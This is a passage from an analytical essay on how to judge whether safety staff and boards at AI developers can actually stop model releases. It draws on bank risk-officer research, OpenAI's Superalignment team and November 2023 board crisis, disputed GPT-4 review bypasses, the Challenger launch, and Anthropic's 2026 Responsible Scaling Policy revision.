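Banks provide the numbers that the Boeing review lacks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From annual filings they collected six facts about each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
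- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average across the banks.

They combined the six into an index with a standard method that weights them to capture as much of the variation among banks as possible. Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

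Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, after allowing for size and other differences. Higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index went with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the method. That is equivalent to a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on a bad day, instead of the average 4.7%. The 13.2% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so a permanent difference in culture between banks can't explain it.

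The effect is modest, but it is evidence against a possibility Ellul and Yerramilli considered, that banks might appoint risk managers only to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with the trading desks. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. If all the appointments were like this, the index should have had no connection with later losses.

The study also suggests that an officer's rank and pay are more useful to record than whether the post exists. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one could no longer distinguish a careful bank from a careless one. Rank and pay still could, since even in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of banks. Likewise, once every AI developer has a head of safety, having one will not show which developers are careful.

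The risk officer's standing may not itself reduce risk, since cautious banks may both give the risk officer more standing and take fewer risks. Banks that suffered heavily in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores over the following decade and did not improve faster than other banks, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk persists and influences both the risk officer's standing and the risks the bank takes. Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2016), in *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk*, found lower scores on the same index at banks whose chief executives they classed as materialistic. A new chief executive who cares less about risk might cut the risk officer's pay and approve riskier loans in the same year, but no decision right would have moved if the chief executive had always made the final decision.

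Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests suggesting that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the entire result, but they concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Their study is good evidence that a risk officer's standing is worth watching, though a fall in that standing could mean either a transfer of decision rights or a change of priorities.

### The Superalignment team

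OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, over the next four years.

The promise committed OpenAI to less than it seemed to. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so later purchases would not increase the amount. The computing power was for the problem as a whole, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. The promise also had no timetable. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said nobody ever explained whether the figure meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until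 a large final instalment. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have supplied almost nothing in the first year without breaking its promise.

The reported shortfall was too large for wording alone to explain. Six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got its computing power through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

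Whether control had changed hands depends on when the shortage began. Five of the sources said it worsened after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman with Sutskever's support and then took him back. Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. According to the sources, he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. For about six months, the team's co-leader was not leading it, but a check for vacant posts would not have shown this. On this account, executives kept the same formal power over the budget while the team lost its influence on how they used it.

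A sixth source told Kahn that the team had been short of computing power from the start. If so, the team had little influence to lose, and the leadership had promised more than it was prepared to give. A list of the team's requests before and after November 2023, with the size of each and the response, would largely settle whether the team lost influence. The list would also need to include other teams' requests, in case everyone was short.

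Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". These complaints are about priorities and resources, and neither describes someone losing the power to stop a release. OpenAI's announcement had never given the team that power, and the company's Preparedness Framework assigned the advice on releases to a different group. The case therefore shows how a company can leave a safety team short of resources, but it is poor evidence that a veto changed hands.

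OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. Goldman (2024) reported that the company folded the team's work into its wider research. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman.

### Other reasons to leave or reorganise

People leave because they want higher pay, are exhausted, or disagree with a policy that the company was entitled to adopt. Some of Boeing's most experienced staff retired during the pandemic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, said that he had gradually lost trust in its leadership, which could happen even if the leaders stayed the same. The departures and new reporting lines at OpenAI in July and August 2026 also need to be checked for explanations other than a change in who decides.

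Rosie Campbell's departure falls in between. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her court testimony that, at the end of 2024, she learned OpenAI was going to dissolve its AGI Readiness Team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a person). Members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. Her testimony is evidence about which safety work OpenAI would support, but not about whether anyone on the team had been able to block anything.

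A departing employee's silence is also hard to interpret. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose vested equity (shares they had already earned) for criticising the company. Altman said he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. While the terms stood, an employee who left without complaint may have been content or may have been protecting a large part of their savings. The most useful departure statements name a decision, a date and the person who overruled the objection.

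A reporting line into research is also ambiguous because a developer may have good reasons not to separate safety staff from other researchers. The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought separating the Superalignment researchers from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an us-versus-them dynamic. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and harmony between safety and capabilities. Their answer could be a self-serving excuse, but separation does have costs. At Boeing, some employees had become hesitant to discuss compliance with the certifying engineers, and a contentious conversation could look like interference. The FAA panel thought the lack of open exchange during design might be hampering the engineering.

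Safety staff inside a research division may hear about a dangerous result months earlier, while the model is still easy to change. But the person they need to overrule may also write their performance review. Both can be true at once, so the reporting line alone doesn't show whether they gained or lost power.

### Combinations that are hard to explain away

Signs that control has moved often have the same cause, so counting each one separately can overstate the evidence. Suppose we start with a one in five chance that control has moved at Brackley. The head of safety resigns, which we judge twice as likely if control has moved as if it hasn't, so the chance rises to one in three. Her team then gets a new reporting line, which we also judge twice as likely if control has moved. If the two signs were independent, the chance would rise to one in two. But her team needed a new boss as soon as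 she resigned, so the second sign adds almost nothing and the chance should stay close to one in three.

A combination of signs is stronger evidence when the innocent explanation for one sign makes the others less likely. If Brackley moves its safety team into research to involve the team earlier, the team should attend more meetings about new models. If the team instead attends fewer and loses its direct access to the board, earlier involvement is no longer a believable reason for the move.

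Budgets allow a similar check. A general shortage of computing power should affect every team. If the head of research takes over the safety team's budget and starts refusing its requests while granting similar ones from his own teams, a shortage cannot explain the difference. In the Superalignment case, the team's requests were refused and, if most of the sources are right, the refusals became worse at a particular date. The case remains suggestive because it lacks a comparison with other teams.

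A vacancy is stronger evidence that decision rights have moved if the new appointee doesn't get the post's former powers. A slow search could explain why Brackley's head of research signs off two launches while the company has no head of safety, but not why he keeps the final signature after the new head arrives.

The clearest combination is a sequence in which the head of safety objects to B6, the chief executive removes her, and her successor approves the same model on the same evidence under the same written standard. One replacement could still be innocent, since she may have been difficult to work with and her successor may honestly see less danger. If the successor instead objects too, and the chief executive also replaces him, then the chief executive holds the decision.

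## The view that only a stop that has been used or tested shows who decides

The two dismissals at Brackley are convincing because someone objected and everyone could see what happened next. A third view is that only this kind of evidence shows who decides. Charters, job titles and reporting lines are predictions about what would happen if someone objected, and on this view they count for little until someone does.

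The political scientist Robert Dahl gave this view its classic form in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He proposed that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second would not otherwise do. A man on a street corner who commands passing cars to keep to the right has no power over the drivers, who would keep right anyway, whereas a policeman who sends them down a side street does. Similarly, a safety panel's record of approving launches the whole company wants, however long, is no evidence of the panel's power.

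Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. For a safety panel, these are the chance that the developer releases a model when the panel approves and the chance that it does so when the panel objects. If Brackley releases 95% of the models its panel approves and 5% of those it opposes, the difference is 0.9 and the panel has nearly complete control. If Brackley instead releases 90% of the models the panel opposes, the difference is 0.05 and the panel is in effect an adviser. If a panel has never objected, there is no data for the second probability, so people who hold this view don't credit the panel with any power.

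Even a large difference can mislead. Dahl tried a similar method on US senators and noticed that a senator with no opinions, who guessed how the majority would vote and voted with it, would rank as the most powerful. A panel that objects only when it hears that the chief executive no longer wants a launch would look just as powerful.

### A name, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues turn this way of thinking into a standard for AI developers. A company that claims someone can say no should supply four things:

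- the name of a person with defined authority, whom others can ask afterwards why they decided as they did;
- the date when the arrangement took effect;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged, changed or stopped;
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested while independent observers watched, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

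They call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee meets about half of this standard. It has a starting date and a named chair, Zico Kolter, but he cited confidentiality when he declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, so outsiders have neither a count of stops nor an example of one.

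Rosenbacke and colleagues give more weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop them, than to the number of stops. On a Toyota assembly line, where any worker can pull a cord that halts production, frequent stops may mean either that people are vigilant or that earlier stages let too many faults through. Counting also changes behaviour. A surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients, and a panel that has to show some stops can block a few harmless releases.

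A count of stops leaves out the problems that are fixed without one. Suppose Brackley's panel challenges nine proposed releases in a year. The product group fixes the problem in eight of them, and the panel stops the ninth. A rival's panel also challenges nine, but its product group changes nothing, and the panel manages to stop only four. The rival has four times as many stops, but five of its releases went ahead with the problems still in them.

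A changed decision doesn't prove that the panel has a veto either, because an adviser with no power to block anything can change a decision by persuading the product group. Stronger evidence comes from cases where the product group still disagreed with the panel but changed the plan anyway, since persuasion can't explain those.

An unsuccessful challenge is also worth recording. The Sun Journal carried a report that testers compressed the safety evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o into a single week, despite complaints from employees. The employees expected the model to pass, so they were objecting more to the process than to the release. Still, the episode is evidence that they did not control the schedule.

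### Why a strong veto may never be used

The main objection to this view is that people who expect a veto avoid provoking it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, and it can badly distort a record of stops.

Suppose Brackley's product group has twenty ideas for risky releases. The group gains 10 from each one that goes out and loses 20 on each one the panel blocks, because months of preparation go to waste. If *q* is the chance of a block, the group will propose a release only when 10(1 − *q*) is greater than 20*q*, that is, when *q* is below one third. A panel that blocks a quarter of the proposals it sees will stop about five. A panel that never blocks anything will have no stops on its record, and neither will one that would block nine in ten, because the group will never send it a risky proposal.

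Investors in Anthropic may hold a veto of this sort. Gioino (2026) explains in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a supermajority of them can terminate the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, expects the trustees to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans, because the trustees don't want to lose their positions. He also concedes that the arrangement is untested. This power would not count under the exercised-stop test, although it may already be affecting what the trustees are willing to try.

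This objection can excuse too much, since any idle panel could claim that its veto goes unused because people fear it. Banking supervision suggests checking whether people act on the panel's warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that supervisors use their milder powers about a thousand times for every use of the strongest, and that mild warnings work only if the recipient believes an order could follow. FINMA, the Swiss banking supervisor, used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse and expressed concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. If a panel's warnings usually bring changes, the threat of its veto may well be the reason. If people ignore the warnings and the panel still doesn't use its veto, they have probably stopped expecting it to.

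Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised a different objection to Dahl in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), arguing that power also lies in keeping a question from coming up for decision. In their example, a professor resolves to attack an established policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits silent, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. The minutes contain no proposal or objection, so a researcher who studied only recorded decisions would conclude that the faculty was content.

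Helen Toner, who was a director of OpenAI when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, said that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to Fortune (2024). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The board didn't veto ChatGPT, but nobody asked it in time, so the launch doesn't show whether a veto would have stopped the release. Management may have sincerely thought that a free preview of a chatbot didn't need to go to the board, but whoever decides what goes to the board still has a good deal of power over it.

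### Finding a veto that nobody has used

A drill can test a veto without waiting for a dangerous model. Brackley could send its panel realistic but alarming test results, let the panel say no, and see whether the launch stops. The drill would also show whether the engineers who can open access obey the panel or call the head of research first. It reveals more when fewer people know it's a drill. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test that mixes flawed submissions in with real ones, but it checks whether reviewers notice a problem, not whether others obey them.

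OpenAI promised something similar when it introduced its Preparedness Framework. It said the Preparedness team would run regular safety drills to test the company "against the pressures of our business and our own culture", as Lokmat Times reported. The 2025 version gave these drills a lower priority. Business pressure is also hard to simulate, because a chief executive loses nothing by obeying a veto in a drill. A successful drill is therefore good evidence that the procedure works, but weaker evidence that the panel would win a dispute with money at stake.

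Withdrawn proposals come from real disputes, with real losses at stake. If Brackley's product group drops a launch date the day after the panel's chair reads the draft and shows disapproval, the panel has probably stopped the launch without a vote. But companies also drop products because customers aren't interested or a rival got there first. Comparing releases that the panel can veto with releases that it can't helps to tell these explanations apart. If the product group withdraws risky public launches but goes ahead with equally risky "previews", which the panel can't veto, the veto is the most likely reason for the difference.

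Added safeguards leave a similar trace in the differences between the first draft of a launch plan and the plan that went ahead. The best evidence is a safeguard that appeared after the panel objected, burdened the product group, and does not appear in plans that never go to the panel. Once people start counting such changes, though, a product group can propose a launch with one safeguard that is far too weak so that it has something to concede.

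All of this evidence is in drafts, calendars and messages inside the company. Someone who has only the list of final decisions usually cannot tell a feared panel from an irrelevant one.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors supported the decision: Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Altman returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

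A record of exercised powers would include the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, which took effect at once, with Mira Murati becoming interim chief executive. But people with no written right to choose the chief executive overturned the decision within a week, so the test has to include whether a stop held as well as whether someone used it.

| Who | Means of pressure | Written right to choose the chief executive? |
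|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Dismissing Altman and refusing to step down | Yes |
| Employees | Leaving together | No |
| Microsoft | Offering the employees jobs; supplying OpenAI's computing power | No |
| Other executives | Warning the board that the company would collapse | No |
| Altman | Refusing terms for his return | No |

Gioino reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. No single employee could have forced the board to act, and the threat was believable largely because Microsoft had given them somewhere to go. Not everyone who wanted Altman back trusted him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she signed the letter calling for his return because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Murati testified that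 Altman had sometimes been deceptive with her, but that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Each person who backed Altman because they feared a collapse also made a collapse more likely if he stayed away, which gave the next person more reason to back him.

The directors could have refused. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025 describes a meeting in which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and remembered the others as much more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. Without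 the merger, the board had to choose between taking Altman back and risking the loss of the company.

The bargaining also covered who would sit on the board. Altman and Murati exchanged 78 texts between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, Fortune (2026) reported. In other messages Altman wrote that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that one proposed arrangement would not work. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board. The board could still dismiss the chief executive on paper, but different people now held that power, and Altman had had a say in who they were. If control changed hands that week, it did so through a change in the board's membership, which would not show up in a comparison of the board's written powers before and after.

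### What the testimony added

Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, had sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The case produced sworn accounts of matters previously known through leaks. Sutskever's is the most useful for judging formal powers. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was "not feasible" until several directors had left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Throughout that year the board had the written right to dismiss Altman, which would have made it look powerful to anyone reading its charter, but Sutskever, who sat on it, thought an attempt would fail.

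Sutskever also said that he sent a 52-page memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a self-deleting email because he worried about leaks. He kept the memo from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". If Sutskever was right, Altman could have kept the question of his own dismissal off the agenda, which is the kind of power that Bachrach and Baratz described.

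McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, but that the directors had come to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported. Toner had already been more specific, saying on a podcast that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to a second article in Fortune (2024). A board that cannot trust what it is told could keep all its powers and still not know when to use them.

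Altman told the jury that his dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had given little reason for it beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella called the directors' handling of it "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about the reasons. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

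These accounts suggest that the board might have succeeded in removing Altman if it had explained its reasons and won over Murati and a few other executives beforehand. It may also be that no board could have removed him against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft. We can't tell from one failed attempt whether the board's right to remove him was worthless or was real but badly used.

The witnesses also had their own interests. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies, and Sutskever still has a financial stake in OpenAI. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, but the verdict doesn't establish whose account of November 2023 was accurate.

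That week doesn't show that the board couldn't have delayed a model. Hundreds of people may threaten to resign over the loss of their chief executive, but they are unlikely to do so over a three-week delay. The crisis may still have weakened the board's smaller powers. A chief executive who has survived one dismissal has less reason to fear another, and so less reason to agree when the board asks for a delay.

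### Did early GPT-4 models pass the joint safety board?

Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. If releases went ahead without its approval, its veto was weaker than it looked. Three episodes are disputed, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The first concerns changes to GPT-4. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, not from testimony or a document. If the account is accurate, the directors received a false report, but that doesn't show that OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval.

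The evidence is much better for the second episode, in which Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on Indian users in late 2022. Fortune (2023) found that one of them had complained about Bing's chatbot on Microsoft's forum on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared. The complaint proves that a chatbot was in use but not which model it ran on. In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether Microsoft later added a newer model to the test.

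In a 2024 letter to Altman, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote that GPT-4 had been part of the Indian test before the safety board approved it. They added that Microsoft had at first denied this but changed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Campbell later testified to the same sequence of events. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

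It is reasonable to treat the Indian test as a real bypass, given the testimony and the withdrawn denial. But it was Microsoft that gave users the model. OpenAI's directors reportedly heard about it late and by accident. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports that one director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it.

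Microsoft also seems to have made the final decision on the wider launch. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly and that Microsoft went ahead. On that account, OpenAI's role in the launch was advisory, even though it had built the model.

The third episode, over GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, involves two disputes, the first of which is about what Altman said. A screenshot, apparently from Murati's Slack messages, shows him reporting that the company's lawyers thought the model didn't need to go to the joint board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that this was untrue and that she had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's lead counsel also denied that the lawyers had given this advice. That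 denial supports Murati's account, and the screenshot is consistent with it.

The other dispute is whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review, and there is very little evidence about it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended at trial that Altman had released the model without one. An expert on nonprofit governance then testified that no board should tolerate such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo's facts were true. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, but under questioning he said that everything he knew about it came from Murati. He had never spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the joint board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

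Even if Murati is right, the joint board may have had more authority than the episode first suggests. Altman would not have needed a legal excuse to avoid its review if everyone already ignored the board. If he did invent one, he presumably thought that Murati would otherwise insist on the review. The board's records would settle most of this if they give the date it approved each version of a model and someone compares those dates with the day the first user gained access.

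### When the government stops a release

A company can also withdraw a model because someone outside it objected. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described both events in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

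The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows only that the Commerce Department could stop the company. Anthropic would have had to comply whether its safety staff had a veto over every release or it had no safety staff at all, so the withdrawal doesn't show who held the power inside the company. A simple count of halted releases would miss this, adding one for Anthropic and perhaps half of one for OpenAI.

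OpenAI's case is slightly more informative, because the government made a request and somebody at the company agreed to it. That person evidently had the power to limit a launch. This doesn't show that they could have done so on safety grounds, against the chief executive's wishes and without the government's support.

Government pressure can also produce caution that looks voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. If a company waits out those 30 days after finishing a model, an outsider could easily mistake the delay for a hold by the safety team. A company that expects officials to object may not propose the launch at all, just as Brackley's product group kept its riskiest ideas away from a strict panel.

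The order of events can help separate the two. An internal objection that came before the government's is some evidence of a veto, particularly if the company had already acted on it. A hold that continues after the government has withdrawn its objection is better evidence. If Anthropic had kept one of its two models offline after the restrictions ended, while its sales staff were asking for it back, someone inside the company would have needed enough power to keep it offline.

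## The view that priorities drifted while the decision-makers stayed the same

A safety panel can keep all its powers and still approve in December what it would have blocked in January, because its priorities have changed. On a fourth view, this is the usual reason an AI developer's safety decisions weaken.

The best argument for this view is that ordinary pressures are enough to explain the change. If a chief executive holds back a model for a month and a rival releases a similar one, the delay seems to have cost a lot of money and protected nobody, so the next delay is harder to justify. Growth makes waiting more expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which he didn't consider good growth. He also reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose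 to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. An executive who believes that has a reason to accept more risk, regardless of who holds the veto.

Uneventful launches have a similar effect. If each launch carries a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, twenty in a row will pass without one 82% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the figure is 98%. Twenty quiet launches therefore barely help to tell the two risks apart, but people who worked through them will probably feel that they have learned a great deal. Some of what they learned may be sound, since they also saw particular safeguards hold up against particular attacks, so a panel that has grown more relaxed isn't always mistaken.

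Priorities can drift over time without anyone losing power, whereas a transfer of control takes power from someone, and people who lose power tend to complain. Drift is therefore probably the better guess before looking at any evidence. But it can explain almost any bad decision, because one can always suppose that the people responsible had stopped worrying. A claim of drift needs its own evidence, ideally a record of what the same people thought about similar risks a few years apart.

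### Two accounts of the Challenger launch

Such a record exists for the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA had discussed the cold with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, in a teleconference the evening before the launch.

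The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, reconstructed that evening in its 1986 report. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the O-ring temperature at the coldest earlier launch. NASA's booster managers attacked their reasoning, and Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior executive told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers, two of whom had kept arguing against launching. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the original recommendation.

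In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used interviews and NASA's own documents to trace the O-ring problem back to the early shuttle flights. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure. Engineers first saw damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, decided that the joint had enough margin, and recommended flying again. The damage came back, sometimes worse, and each time the engineers and managers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. When soot got past a seal in January 1985, on the coldest flight so far, Thiokol still judged the condition acceptable. A year later, its engineers had to contradict their own earlier conclusions to argue against launching Challenger.

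The two accounts rest on different records.

| Record | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Testimony about the teleconference; Thiokol's charts from before the break and its signed recommendation from after it | Managers overruled the engineers |
| Reviews of flight readiness from 1981 onwards | The same people accepted more and more damage |
| NASA's formal constraint on launches from July 1985, and its waivers for every later flight | The restriction survived on paper while its holder stopped enforcing it |
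| An engineer's memo of July 1985 warning that the seals could cost lives | Some engineers had not accepted the risk |

Someone who read only the testimony would see managers taking a decision away from engineers, while the reviews alone would show almost no conflict. The two accounts are compatible, and the commission partly combined them. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, observed that NASA and Thiokol had accepted increasing risk apparently because they had got away with it before.

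The commission's account seems right about the last evening. The forecast didn't change during Thiokol's break, but the engineers' "no" was the company's position before the break and not after it. Thiokol's managers had always had the right to sign the recommendation, though, so their formal authority didn't change either. The vice president of engineering also testified that the burden of proof had shifted. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night he felt Thiokol had to prove it wasn't. If so, the standard changed at the same meeting where the engineers lost the argument. Vaughan's account better explains why the argument was so hard to win, since five years of approvals had left the engineers with few grounds for treating this flight as different.

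### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic announced that it had changed its standard, so readers don't need to infer the change from accident records. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, with a rewritten version 3.0.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To pursue the company's own safety plans, and to recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
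| When to stop | When a model needs safeguards that are not in place | When Anthropic is clearly ahead, or when all its close competitors can show strong safety and it has yet to match them |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
| Board and trust | Learn of a decision before the company goes ahead | Learn of it promptly afterwards; must both approve if the case leans heavily on the risks from other developers |
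| Changes to the policy | Chief executive and officer propose; board approves after consulting the trust | The same |

Under its old promise, Anthropic would monitor each new model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If the new model became as capable as one that already required stronger security, and that security wasn't ready, the company would pause training. If temporary protections also failed, it would withdraw a released model or delete the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. It thought such steps should rarely be necessary.

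In the new version, Anthropic gave up most of its promise to stop and took on more disclosure duties. It says that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of what it calls public goals, not "hard commitments", and promised a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers models capable of greatly speeding up AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

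Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models on its own, since one study had found that security against the best-equipped states was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

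Competition is a factor throughout. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising an article in TIME, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was also under pressure at the time from a dispute with the Pentagon, which City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* describes alongside the revision. But that dispute was about how the military could use Claude, which the scaling policy doesn't cover.

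Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Since the company can rewrite the new version at any time, he thinks everything now depends on trust, and he advises readers to treat it as a plan. Nathan Calvin of Encode also faults the company for the revision. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including strict filtering of biological questions and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

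Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), defended the change in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that Anthropic had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He is right about the text, since a footnote in version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. But the footnote described a future emergency, and when Anthropic made the revision, it said that the situation it feared, in which a pause would leave the least careful developers setting the pace, had not yet arisen. Critics can fairly say that the company made an emergency exception its general policy early.

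The timing of the revision fits both interpretations. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. This supports the company's complaint about ambiguous thresholds, but it is also what one would expect if a company were rewriting a rule shortly before the rule became burdensome.

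#### Did the approvers change?

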